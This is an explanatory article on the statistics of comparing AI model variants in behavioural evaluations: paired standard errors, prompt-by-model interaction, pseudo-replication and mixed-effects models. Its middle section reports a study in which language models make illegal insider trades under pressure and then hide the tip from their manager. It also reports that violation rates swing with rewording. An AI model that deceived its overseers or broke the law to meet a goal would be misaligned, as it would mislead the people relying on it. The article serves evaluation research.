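# Telling real differences between AI model variants from noise in behavioural evaluations

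## Why a large spread within each model does not settle the comparison

A behavioural evaluation tests how an AI model tends to act, rather than how much it knows. The evaluator puts the model in a set of situations and measures how often, or how strongly, it shows a behaviour such as flattering the user, deceiving or refusing a request. Many of these evaluations compare model variants, which are closely related models such as two successive releases, two checkpoints from one training run, or a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). Variants tend to behave alike, so their scores often differ by only a few points on a scale of 100.

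Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the choice of model. The same model may flatter much more or much less when the evaluator rewords a question. Even two replies to identical wording can differ, because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random. Suppose model B scores 5 points higher than model A on flattery, while each model's score varies by 20 points from wording to wording. The 5-point difference may be noise, but an evaluator can't tell from the size of that variation alone. It depends mostly on whether the two models' scores rise and fall on the same wordings.

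### The parts of a score

In a flattery test, a user might share a mediocre short story and ask for an opinion. This scenario is an item, which is one question, task or scenario in the test. The user could ask in many ways ("What do you think of my story?", "Please give me feedback on this"), and each wording meant to ask the same thing is a prompt variant. A rollout is one reply sampled from a model on one prompt. A judge, usually another language model, rates each reply from 0 (frank) to 100 (gushing).

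A simple statistical model treats each rating as a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + rollout noise

Suppose the overall mean, taken over both models and all the wordings a user might choose, is 50. The model effect is the difference between one model's average over all those wordings and the overall mean. If it is −2.5 for A and +2.5 for B, the evaluator wants to know the true gap between them, which is 5.

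The prompt effect is the average amount by which a wording raises or lowers the two models' scores. Suppose "Please give me feedback on this" lowers A's score by 20 points and B's by only 10. The prompt effect is then −15. The remaining differences, −5 for A and +5 for B, are the model-by-prompt interaction, which is how differently a change of prompt affects each model's score. On this wording A should average 50 − 2.5 − 15 − 5 = 27.5. If one of A's replies scores 40, the extra 12.5 points are rollout noise, the variation between replies from the same model to the same prompt.

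Evaluation researchers use longer and shorter versions of this sum. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for the item, the judge and the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) starts from a shorter sum of a model effect, a question effect common to all models, and a residual that holds everything else.

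Both authors treat the model as a fixed effect and the prompts or questions as random effects. An effect is fixed when the evaluator cares about the particular things tested, as with models A and B. It is random when the things tested represent a larger population, as when twenty wordings represent all the ways users might ask. The evaluator then only needs to know how much the effect varies from one wording to another. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the standard deviation (SD), which is in the same units as the score. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of the values lie within one SD of the mean.

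### Standard error, p-value and power

If an evaluator repeated the whole test many times with fresh wordings and fresh replies, the gap would vary somewhat from run to run. The standard deviation of those gaps is the standard error of the gap. The evaluator can estimate it from a single run because the average of n independent values has 1/n the variance of a single value. For example, the average of a hundred independent measurements has a tenth of the standard deviation of one measurement.

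*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, applies standard confidence intervals to language model evaluations. The evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimated gap to get a 95% confidence interval. If the evaluation were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true gap. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

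The p-value expresses the same comparison as the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two models had the same true average. A gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors has a p-value of 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the models are the same, though people often read it that way. The 5% threshold sets only the false alarm rate, so one in twenty pairs of models with the same true average will pass the test.

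Power is the probability that a test will detect a true gap of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. An evaluation with 20% power for a 5-point gap would miss that gap four times out of five, so a null result from it is very weak evidence that the models behave alike.

### What a subtraction removes

Suppose A and B answer the same P prompts, with R rollouts per model on each prompt. A's average on any one prompt is the sum of the overall mean, A's model effect, the prompt effect, A's interaction with that prompt, and the average of R noise terms. B's average is the same sum with B's own model effect, interaction and noise. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the overall mean and the prompt effect, which by definition shifts both models equally. This leaves the difference between the model effects (the true gap), the difference between the interactions, and the difference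 between the averaged noise terms.

Getting from there to a standard error takes two rules. The first is that the variances of independent quantities add up, even when one subtracts the quantities themselves. The two interactions therefore contribute twice the interaction variance. The other is the rule for averages given above: each model's noise has its variance divided by R, so the two together contribute twice the rollout variance divided by R. Averaging the differences over P prompts divides everything by P:

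variance of the gap, shared prompts = 2 × (interaction variance) / P + 2 × (rollout variance) / (P × R)

The standard error of the gap is the square root of this variance. Taking the difference on each shared prompt before averaging is called a paired comparison. The formula does not include the prompt variance, so the standard error would be the same whether wordings shifted both models' scores by 5 points or by 35.

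Now let the two models answer separate sets of P prompts, as happens when two teams each write their own flattery test. A may by luck have drawn the wordings that invite praise. Nothing cancels that luck, and it enters once for each model:

variance of the gap, separate prompts = the expression above + 2 × (prompt variance) / P

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the two designs to school exams. If one student scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, the first may only have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, the 10-point gap would be stronger evidence that the first student is better.

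*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) works through this algebra for psychology experiments. When every participant goes through both conditions, differences between participants' average levels drop out of the standard error of the difference between conditions, but variation in how participants respond to the condition remains, along with the residual error. When each participant goes through only one condition, all three contribute to the standard error. The same reasoning applies to model evaluations, with prompts in place of participants and models in place of conditions.

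### One gap of 5 points, three standard errors

In an invented example, B scores 5 points above A on the 0 to 100 scale, and the prompt SD and rollout SD are both 20. Each model answers 20 prompts with 20 rollouts on each, for 400 replies per model. The cases differ only in the size of the interaction and in whether the models share their prompts.

With shared prompts and an interaction SD of 5, the variance is 2 × 25/20 + 2 × 400/400 = 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, so the standard error is 2.1. If the interaction SD is 15 instead, the first term becomes 2 × 225/20 = 22.5 and the standard error rises to 4.9. If the interaction SD is 5 but each model has its own prompts, the prompt variance adds 2 × 400/20 = 40 to the original 4.5, and the standard error is 6.7.

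| Design | Interaction SD | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompts | 5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| Shared prompts | 15 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.31 | −4.7 to 14.7 |
| Separate prompts | 5 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 | −8.1 to 18.1 |

The gap passes the 5% test in the first case and fails in the other two, even though the prompt SD is four times the gap in every row. (With only 20 prompts, the t-distribution is more appropriate. It replaces 1.96 with 2.09, which doesn't change the results.) An evaluator who looked at each model separately would see its prompt averages vary with an SD of about 21 points in the first case and 25 in the second, a difference hardly anyone would act on. The two cases differ clearly only in the gaps between B and A on individual prompts. These gaps have an SD of about 9 points in the first case and 22 in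 the second, where B would be the less flattering model on roughly four prompts in ten.

### More rollouts or more prompts

Running more rollouts requires no new writing, so an evaluator with an unconvincing result may be inclined to do it. In the second case it would barely help. R appears only in the second term of the formula, which contributes 2 of the 24.5 units of variance. Unlimited rollouts would remove that term but lower the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.7. The difference between the models varies so much from prompt to prompt that twenty prompts are too few to estimate a 5-point gap reliably, however precisely the evaluator measures each one.

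The same 400 replies per model would give a much more precise comparison if they came from 400 different prompts with one rollout each. The variance of the difference would then be 2 × 225/400 + 2 × 400/400, or about 3.1, and the standard error 1.8, so a 5-point gap would be easy to tell from noise. But someone would have to write 400 wordings of the same request.

Adding rollouts helps when they account for most of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest gap that the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the same inputs, no number of answers would bring that gap below about 6.6 points.

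Pooling all 400 scores per model and treating them as independent observations makes the second case look better than it is. The standard error would be about 2.3, and the gap would appear significant. But twenty replies to one wording share that wording's interaction, so they are far from independent, and Miller warns against pooled standard errors for this reason. The safe procedure is to average the rollouts on each prompt first and treat those averages as the data.

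Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of prompts that a comparison needs. In the terms used here,

P = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on one prompt) / gap²

where 1.96 belongs to the 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power. At 20 rollouts per prompt, the difference on one prompt has a variance of 2 × 25 + 2 × 400/20 = 90 in the first case and 2 × 225 + 40 = 490 in the second. To detect a true gap of 5 points the evaluator needs about 29 shared prompts in the first case and 154 in the second. With separate prompts and the small interaction the figure is 280 for each model. The 20 prompts of the example give a power of about 65% in the first case, so even that successful result had a one-in-three chance of not appearing. In the second case the power is about 17%.

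### What the twenty prompts stand for

All of these standard errors treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population. But an evaluator might care only about these twenty wordings, perhaps because they are fixed templates in a product. This changes the estimand, the exact quantity that the evaluation is meant to estimate. The interactions on those twenty prompts are now part of that quantity rather than a source of error. Only rollout noise remains, so the standard error is the square root of 2, or about 1.4, and the gap is 3.5 standard errors wide, even in the second case. B is therefore more flattering than A on those twenty wordings, though this does not settle whether it is more flattering in general.

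The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises guidance it published in February 2026, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first but not the second. Both measures are valid, but in behavioural evaluations people nearly always mean the second, because users' prompts differ from the evaluator's.

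An analyst who computes the narrow standard error but draws the broad conclusion commits what psycholinguists call the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) gives the example of a brain region that responds more to the nouns "chair", "house" and "tree" than to the verbs "run", "pay" and "speak". Researchers want to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but a p-value that ignores the sampling of words applies only to those six words.

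Using too small a standard error can produce many false alarms. Suppose that A and B had no true gap in the second case, and the analyst used 1.4 as the standard error when the right figure is 4.9. The analyst would find a significant difference in about 58% of evaluations, when the rate should be 5%. According to Westfall and colleagues, work in other fields of psychology found similar false-positive rates, frequently above 50%, under realistic conditions. In their simulations the distortion was worst with many participants and few stimuli, which is like an evaluation with many rollouts on few prompts.

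### The wrong ratio and the right one

Comparing the gap between two models with the spread within each is the wrong test when the gap is between averages over shared prompts. The spread across prompts includes the prompt effect, which cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's scores from the other's on the same prompts. That spread also does not shrink as the evaluator adds prompts, whereas the error in the gap does. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures how much a model's answer to a question varies over 10 random seeds and over 30 prompt variants, and treats both as noise to be compared with a signal, the spread of average answers across models. This is a fair warning to anyone who would compare one model's answer under one wording with another model's answer under a different wording.

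The observed spread can also overstate the influence of wording. When each prompt gets a single reply, rollout noise gets counted as prompt sensitivity, so *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of robustness to rewording, treats its prompt component as an upper bound. In the first case above, one reply per prompt would show a spread of 29 points, while wording alone produces 21. Separating rollout noise from the effect of wording requires repeated rollouts, which *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses to estimate the components from data.

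The gap between two models should be judged against the standard error of the paired difference. Mandujano Reyes scored six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The questions are different items rather than rewordings of one item, but the algebra is the same. Each answer counts as 0 or 100, so any one model's scores have an SD of roughly 45 points across questions. The best and worst models were only 5.3 points apart, and dividing that gap by the SD would make it look negligible. But the paired standard error was about 1.3 points, so the gap was about four standard errors. Five of the fifteen pairs of models passed the 5% test, and three still passed after a correction for making fifteen comparisons. Most of the precision came from the large number of questions. Pairing added little, since the unpaired standard error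 was about 1.6 points and the same number of pairs passed without pairing.

The evaluator subtracts A's average from B's on each prompt, takes the SD of those differences and divides it by the square root of the number of prompts. She does not need to estimate the five parts of a score separately. In the first case the SD would be about 9.5, and dividing it by the square root of 20 gives 2.1, as before. This method assumes that the prompts are independent draws, but twenty prompts made from four stories with five wordings each are not independent. For such groups Miller uses a clustered standard error, which was about three times as large as the naive one on a reading-comprehension test. The result also holds only for the kind of prompt sampled. If all twenty wordings are polite, a small standard error does not show that the result holds for rude users.

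A reader who has only two published averages and their error bars cannot do this calculation, because it also requires the correlation between the models' prompt-level scores, which measures how closely they rise and fall on the same prompts. That correlation is about 0.90 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Miller gives a formula for computing the paired standard error from the correlation and the two separate standard errors. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that frontier models' question scores correlate at between 0.3 and 0.7 on popular benchmarks, a range that includes the second case but is well below the first. Two checkpoints of one model may well correlate more strongly than that, but the evaluator has to check.

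## An insider-trading test reworded 36 ways

On a well-known test of illegal behaviour, some real models vary across prompts at least as much as in the invented flattery test, where the prompt SD was 20 points. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn published the test in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). A language model plays "Alpha", a stock-trading agent at a struggling firm called WhiteStone Inc. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy to discover trades based on inside information. In an exchange described by Fortune (2023), the model at first declined to trade because of the risk. The user then reminded it that the announcement was hours away and that the firm might not survive a downturn. The model made the illegal trade and later hid the tip from its manager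 in a separate chat.

In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) of the Aithos Foundation tested seven newer models on the scenario in its original wording and in 36 rewordings. Some rewordings changed only the name of the agent, manager, company or stock. Others changed the punctuation, formatting or sentence structure, and some rewrote the whole scenario. They ran each model 300 times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7 to resemble ordinary use, and measured the violation rate, the percentage of trials in which the model made the illegal trade.

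Llama-3.3-70B's violation rate varied by 88.7 percentage points across the wordings. The rates for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2 varied by at least 70 points, and Qwen3-235B's also changed with the wording. To see how much of this was rollout noise, Henselmans and Prinzhorn ran the original wording six times, with 300 trials per run. For all four models, the violation rate varied far less across these six runs than across the rewordings.

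The figures apply to only one temperature. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) had already found that DeepSeek and Qwen made the trade in about 3–5% of trials at temperature 0 and 30–50% at 0.7, while Mistral's rate fell as the temperature rose.

The other three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, rarely or never made the trade under any wording. The researchers acknowledge that this alone does not show the models are robust. Two Claude models might differ in how much pressure it takes to make them trade, but a scenario in which neither ever trades can't detect that difference. The 36 wordings could also miss one that would trigger the trade. If none of 36 randomly chosen wordings produces a violation, the 95% upper limit on the share of all wordings that would produce one is still about 8%. Running more trials on the same 36 wordings doesn't lower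 that limit.

### One model under four company names

A company's name doesn't affect whether a trade is legal, yet Llama-3.3-70B made the trade in 77.3% of trials for WhiteStone Inc, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 43.0% for Meridian Partners and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. The four rates average 65.4%, with an SD of 21 points.

Rollout noise explains almost none of this variation. If a model makes the trade with probability p on each trial, the standard error of its rate over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 2.4 points for a rate of 77.3% over 300 trials, and between 1.9 and 2.9 points for the other names. Noise accounts for about 6 of the total variance of 440 (21 squared), so removing it lowers the SD only from 21.0 to 20.8.

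Suppose a second model makes the trade in 65% of trials under every name. The table compares it with Llama, using 300 trials per model for each name.

| Company name | Llama's rate | Llama minus second model | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% | +12.3 | 3.4 |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% | −12.0 | −3.0 |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% | −22.0 | −5.5 |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% | +23.3 | 7.0 |

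An evaluator who kept the name WhiteStone would conclude that Llama is more prone to insider trading (p = 0.0008), while one who used Granite Capital would conclude the opposite (p = 0.003). Across all four names, the two models differ by only 0.4 points.

The order flips because only Llama reacts to the names. A fine-tuned copy of Llama that reacted the same way, but with every rate 5 points lower, would rank below the original under all four. The interaction is clearly large between model families, since Claude Sonnet 4 stayed near zero on the same wordings across which Llama's rate ranged from about 0% to almost 90%.

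Rankings of several models can be just as fragile. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open model variants by how consistently they extracted the same structure from a prompt, then repeatedly resampled whole prompts with replacement and re-ranked the models each time. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%.

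### What pooling the trials does to a p-value

The 300 trials of the original wording count as a single observation about wordings in general. Running 3,000 would not change the 21-point variation between names.

Pooling trials from several wordings doesn't solve the problem. Llama went through 1,200 trials under the four names, and treating them as independent gives its average rate a standard error of 1.4 points. If the four names are a sample of all the names a company might have, the correct standard error is 21/√4, or 10.5 points. About 20 trials would give the same precision if each one used a different company name.

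Biologists use the term pseudo-replication for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, give the example of a pet-food maker that compares two recipes over 56 meals, all eaten by the same seven cats. The evidence looks fairly good only if one treats the meals as independent. In psychology, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against the same mistake with repeated completions of one prompt, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base their sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions.

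Pooling trials across names can make a p-value far too small. Suppose an evaluator compares Llama with the steady second model under two names, WhiteStone and Phoenix. Llama's rate is higher by 12.3 and 23.3 points, or 17.8 on average. Pooling the 600 trials per model gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a p-value below one in a billion. Using the two differences as the data gives a standard error of 5.5 points and a p-value of 0.19, since an SD estimated from two values is very imprecise. The larger p-value is the better guide here, because the order of the models reverses under the other two names.

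### Clark's argument about words

The stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy goes back to *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) by the psycholinguist Herbert Clark. Researchers at the time allowed for differences between participants but not between words.

Coleman proposed a thought experiment in 1964 that Clark later borrowed. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell it in *Can We Count on LLMs?* and apply it to language models. One experimenter believes that people perform some task better on nouns than on verbs, and another believes the reverse, but people actually do equally well on both. Each experimenter draws a random sample of nouns and verbs and tests participants on it. One happens to draw easy nouns and the other easy verbs, so both can get statistically significant results in opposite directions. In Clark's version each had 20 words, according to Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno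 (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*. The evaluators who chose WhiteStone and Granite Capital have the same problem, with a sample of one name each.

Clark's remedy was to test the effect against both sources of variation. A researcher computes one F statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the noise around it, across participants (F1) and another across words (F2). The two combine into

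min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

With F1 = 8 and F2 = 6, each test passes a typical threshold of about 4, but min F′ is 3.4 and fails. Many researchers found min F′ too strict and instead required only that F1 and F2 each pass. Barr and colleagues found that this looser rule produces more false alarms the more an effect varies between participants and between words.

*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) used simulations to estimate how often such tests give false alarms. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave them at ten times the intended rate or more. The rate could be even higher in the insider-trading test. If company names shift Llama's rate with an SD of 21 points, and the steady model has the same average, a comparison under one randomly chosen name would find a significant difference about 70% of the time.

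Mixed-effects models, which estimate fixed and random effects together, have largely replaced Clark's formula. They avoid the error only if the analyst includes the right random effects. In a comparison of two AI models, that means letting the gap between them vary from prompt to prompt. An analysis that assumes each prompt shifts both AI models equally can have what Barr and colleagues call "catastrophically high" false alarm rates.

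### How to read an 88.7-point spread

The spread that Henselmans and Prinzhorn report is the highest violation rate minus the lowest, a measure they took from earlier work on prompt formatting. It depends on only two of the 36 wordings and tends to grow as researchers try more. If violation rates followed a bell curve with an SD of 10 points, the expected spread would be about 21 points for four wordings, 42 for 36 and 55 for 200, while the SD would stay at about 10. The SD is therefore better for comparing studies that use different numbers of wordings, and it is also needed to calculate a standard error.

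On the same assumption, Llama's 45-point spread over four company names and its 88.7-point spread over 36 wordings both correspond to an SD of a little over 20 points, so the larger spread is not evidence that Llama is twice as sensitive to wording as to company name. The conversion is rough because violation rates can't go below 0% or above 100%.

The comparison with six reruns has a similar flaw, because at a violation rate of 77%, rollout noise alone would produce a spread of about 6 points over six runs and about 10 over 36. Correcting for this makes little difference when the observed spread is 88.7 points, and rewording also greatly increased the SD. The main finding, that wording matters far more than rollout noise for these four models, still holds.

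A chi-square test on each of the nine kinds of rewording checked whether violation counts differed between wordings by more than rollout noise would explain. All four models gave significant results for changes in wording and formatting, and Llama and DeepSeek did so for all nine kinds. This shows that the models are sensitive to such changes, but a small p-value can come from a small effect measured many times. When violation rates are near 50%, a difference of about 8 percentage points between two wordings is significant with 300 trials per wording, and a difference of 0.8 points is significant with 30,000.

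Ball and colleagues' results show that statistically significant effects can differ widely in size. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list, using two wordings of the question and 500 trials of each. On lists of ten items, accuracy was 89.0% with one wording and 96.6% with the other, with a p-value of about six in a million. On lists of 30 items, the rates were 12.4% and 43.6%, a gap about four times as large.

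Henselmans and Prinzhorn report an effect size, Cramér's V, which rescales the chi-square result so that it doesn't grow with the number of trials. It was largest for changes to the overall wording. They call values above 0.29 strong, but the conventional cut-off for two outcomes (trade or no trade) is 0.5. Llama's four company-name rates give a V of about 0.38, which is strong by their standard but moderate by the usual one.

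### Rewordings that may change the dilemma

Some of the variation may be a reasonable response to a different situation. In the original scenario, the tip comes from a "reliable source" and concerns a merger. In one full rewrite, it comes from "a contact" and says that the company whose stock the model might buy is about to acquire another firm. An acquiring company's shares often fall on such news, so the trade is less obviously profitable. The rewrite also renames the trading agent "Gekko", which is the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*.

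Scheurer and colleagues found that the violation rate changes with the pressure on the model, its instructions and its chance of getting caught. A rewording that alters any of these is a new test item, so the difference it causes is not prompt noise. Changing the company names is unlikely to alter them, yet it already produces an SD of 21 points. The full rewrites are more likely to alter them. Henselmans and Prinzhorn keep the rewordings private so that they don't end up in training data, though other researchers can request them.

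### Why the published wording scored higher

All four models that made the trade did so more often under the published wording than on average across the rewordings. The researchers suggest that the rewordings may have removed subtle cues that push models towards insider trading, or that newer models may have learned from the published paper to imitate the behaviour it describes. Scheurer and colleagues had added a canary string, a marker meant to keep a text out of training data, but developers may have missed it.

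Agreement among four models is weaker evidence than it sounds. If wording affects them all in much the same way, a wording that produces above-average scores for all four is closer to one independent observation than to four.

*Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, 2026) followed this up by testing 200 new rewordings, in four groups of 50 that ranged from much shorter than the original to much longer. Each model answered each rewording 100 times. Llama 3.3 made the trade in over 85% of runs on the published wording and about 1% on the much shorter rewordings. Its rates on the other rewordings varied widely but were lower than on the original. Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs on the published wording and close to none on the much shorter rewordings.

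Aithos' full analysis, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, suggests that exposure to the published prompt may have created a blind spot in these two models. But Qwen 3 made the trade about as often on rewordings of similar length as on the original, so whatever raised its rate did not depend on the exact text. Some older models, whose training data predates the paper, also made the trade most often on wordings close to the published one. Aithos grants that the original may be unusually effective at eliciting the trade. If Scheurer and colleagues settled on a wording that worked well on GPT-4, most changes to it would lower the rate. The much shorter versions may also have lost some of the pressure that makes the dilemma hard.

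The follow-up did not settle the cause, which Henselmans and Libert write "remains an open question". This matters when comparing an older release trained before the paper appeared with a newer one trained after it. If exposure does raise the violation rate, the newer release could look worse on the published prompt without being more inclined to trade illegally elsewhere. Testing both models on rewordings that neither has seen would help to reveal this.

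## Twelve models on ten creativity prompts: splitting the variance

In the insider-trading test, changing the company's name could reverse the ranking of two models because they responded differently to the names. An evaluator can measure how large that interaction is compared with the other parts of a score. Jennifer Haase and colleagues (2026) did this for a creativity test in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*.

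The researchers used the Alternate Uses Task, a psychology exercise that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, in this case a plastic bottle. Each of the 12 models answered ten prompts 100 times each, at its provider's default settings. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and a reply's score is the average of its ideas' ratings. The researchers also counted the ideas in each reply and called this count fluency.

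The design is crossed: every model answers every prompt, giving one cell for each of the 120 model-prompt pairs. Because each cell has 100 replies, rollout noise can be separated from the model-by-prompt interaction, which would be impossible with only one reply per cell. An essay-scoring study, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), had one score per cell and therefore treated its highest-order interaction as part of the error.

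| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Rollout noise | 10.56% | 33.70% |
| Remainder | 12.07% | 10.83% |

The remaining variance is the model-by-prompt interaction. Haase and colleagues report it for originality, and for fluency it can be calculated by subtraction. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), by contrast, fits a statistical model without interaction terms and warns that its residual therefore includes more than repeat noise.

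Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels the prompt effect, which is 36% of the variance, but leaves the interaction between model and prompt, which is 12%. In the published cell averages, about half of the interaction in originality comes from a single persona prompt, which tells the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the twelve models on this prompt and eleventh on one that asked it to think step by step.

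On the baseline prompt, the number of ideas (fluency) had an SD of 132 for GPT 5.1 and 1.5 for Mistral Nemo. GPT 5.1 alone accounts for about 60% of the rollout variance in fluency, so the 33.70% figure is a poor guide to how noisy any other model is.

### Mean squares on a small table

Three of the models and three of the prompts are enough to show how the estimation works. The heuristic prompt contains the instruction "be bold, be weird, be clever".

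| Average originality | Baseline | Heuristic | Persona | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.50 | 4.01 | 4.26 | 3.923 |
| GPT 5.2 | 3.50 | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.690 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.39 | 3.65 | 3.51 | 3.517 |
| Prompt average | 3.463 | 3.817 | 3.850 | 3.710 |

Rollout noise comes from the replies inside each cell. Squaring the nine published cell SDs and averaging them gives 0.0080.

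To estimate the interaction, the analyst calculates what each cell would be if model and prompt effects only added up. Claude would then score 3.923 + 3.850 − 3.710 = 4.063 on the persona prompt. It scored 4.26, which is 0.197 higher. The nine squared deviations add up to 0.113. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, the number of deviations that can vary freely once the row and column averages are fixed, gives the interaction mean square, 0.0282. This still includes a little noise because each cell is an average of 100 replies. Subtracting 0.0080/100 leaves an interaction variance of 0.0281.

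The three model averages have a variance of 0.0416. Multiplying by 3, the number of prompts behind each average, gives the model mean square, 0.125. This is too large to be pure model effect, since a model can also have a high average because these three prompts happened to suit it. In expectation,

model mean square = 3 × (model variance) + (interaction variance) + (rollout variance)/100

The interaction mean square estimates the sum of the last two terms, so the model variance is (0.125 − 0.0282)/3, about 0.032. The same steps on the prompt averages give a prompt variance of (0.138 − 0.0282)/3, about 0.037. Prompts make up 35% of the total variance, models 31%, the interaction 27% and rollout noise 8%.

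This arithmetic, applied to all 120 published cells, attributes 39% of the variance to models, 36% to prompts, 13% to the interaction and 11% to rollout noise, each within two percentage points of the published share. The interaction share is twice as large in the small table because that table includes the persona prompt and two models that responded to it very differently.

Although a variance cannot be negative, the subtraction can produce a negative estimate by chance when the true value is near zero, as it may be for the model effect when two variants are very similar. The essay-scoring study sets such estimates to zero. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, does this only when reporting shares and keeps the raw value when calculating errors, so that the change to zero never makes an evaluation look more precise than it is. In Anand's study, the service that relayed calls to the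 models was at first returning stored copies, so 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical and the repeat noise appeared to be zero.

### The same estimate from a mixed-effects model

Haase and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model instead. The model uses the same five-part sum and assumes that each kind of effect follows a bell curve centred on zero. The software searches for the four variances that make the observed scores most probable. It usually does this by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which accounts for the overall mean being an estimate. Plain maximum likelihood does not, so it underestimates some of the variances.

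In the R package lme4, which Messing also uses, the whole model takes one line:

`score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model:prompt)`

When every cell has the same number of replies and no estimate is negative, REML and mean squares give the same estimates. REML handles missing data better, such as the 130 replies that Haase and colleagues lost to timeouts in the scoring service, and it doesn't return negative variances. Anand considers REML the better choice for a single final fit but uses mean squares because they are quick enough to recompute hundreds of times. The Python package *GeneralizIT* (2024) also calculates the variance components from mean squares for classical designs.

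An evaluator comparing two particular variants should change the formula to `score ~ model + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model:prompt)`, which treats the models as fixed. With complete data this gives the same standard error as subtracting one model's average from the other's on each prompt.

The interaction term also affects significance tests. In a test that treated prompts as fixed effects, Haase and colleagues found an F statistic of 3,607 for the differences between models. That test compares the differences with rollout noise alone, so its result applies only to these ten prompts. Dividing the model mean square by the interaction mean square instead gives an F statistic of about 30. The twelve models clearly differ on either test, but the choice of test could change the result if the differences were smaller.

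### How much ten prompts can reveal

The published 95% interval for the share of variance in originality explained by the prompt runs from 35.82% to 37.14%. Haase and colleagues obtained it by resampling replies within each cell, keeping the same ten prompts and twelve models each time. The interval therefore reflects how much the share would vary with new replies to the same prompts, but not with ten new prompts.

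The second kind of uncertainty is far larger. Ten prompt averages have only nine degrees of freedom, because any nine deviations from their mean determine the tenth. If prompt effects follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true value of a mean square with nine degrees of freedom runs from 0.47 to 3.3 times the estimate. This gives a range of 0.013 to 0.099 for the prompt variance, around an estimate of 0.029. With the other components held at their estimates, the prompt share of the variance ranges from about 21% to 66%.

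Estimates of the interaction are much steadier because every combination of model and prompt contributes to them. The interaction has 11 × 9 = 99 degrees of freedom, and the same calculation puts its true value between 23% below and 35% above the estimate. This precision is useful because the error in a comparison on shared prompts depends on the interaction and not on the prompt variance. Anand found the same contrast in a study of 42 systems, where the smallest detectable gap was uncertain by about 7% either way and the variance between systems was uncertain by more than 100% of its value.

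Even the interaction estimate is less reliable than its 99 degrees of freedom suggest, because the calculation assumes that all prompts interact with the models to a similar extent, and the persona prompt clearly breaks that assumption. In a study of two variants and ten prompts, the interaction estimate would also have only nine degrees of freedom.

### Rewordings, or requests for more originality?

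All ten prompts ask for uses of a plastic bottle, so in that sense they are one item, but they don't all ask for the same thing. They comprise a baseline, five prompting strategies and four minor variations. One strategy tells the model to avoid generic ideas, another tells it to push for the unexpected, and the persona prompt describes a person who has fresh ideas when nobody else does. These instructions ask for originality, which is what the test scores.

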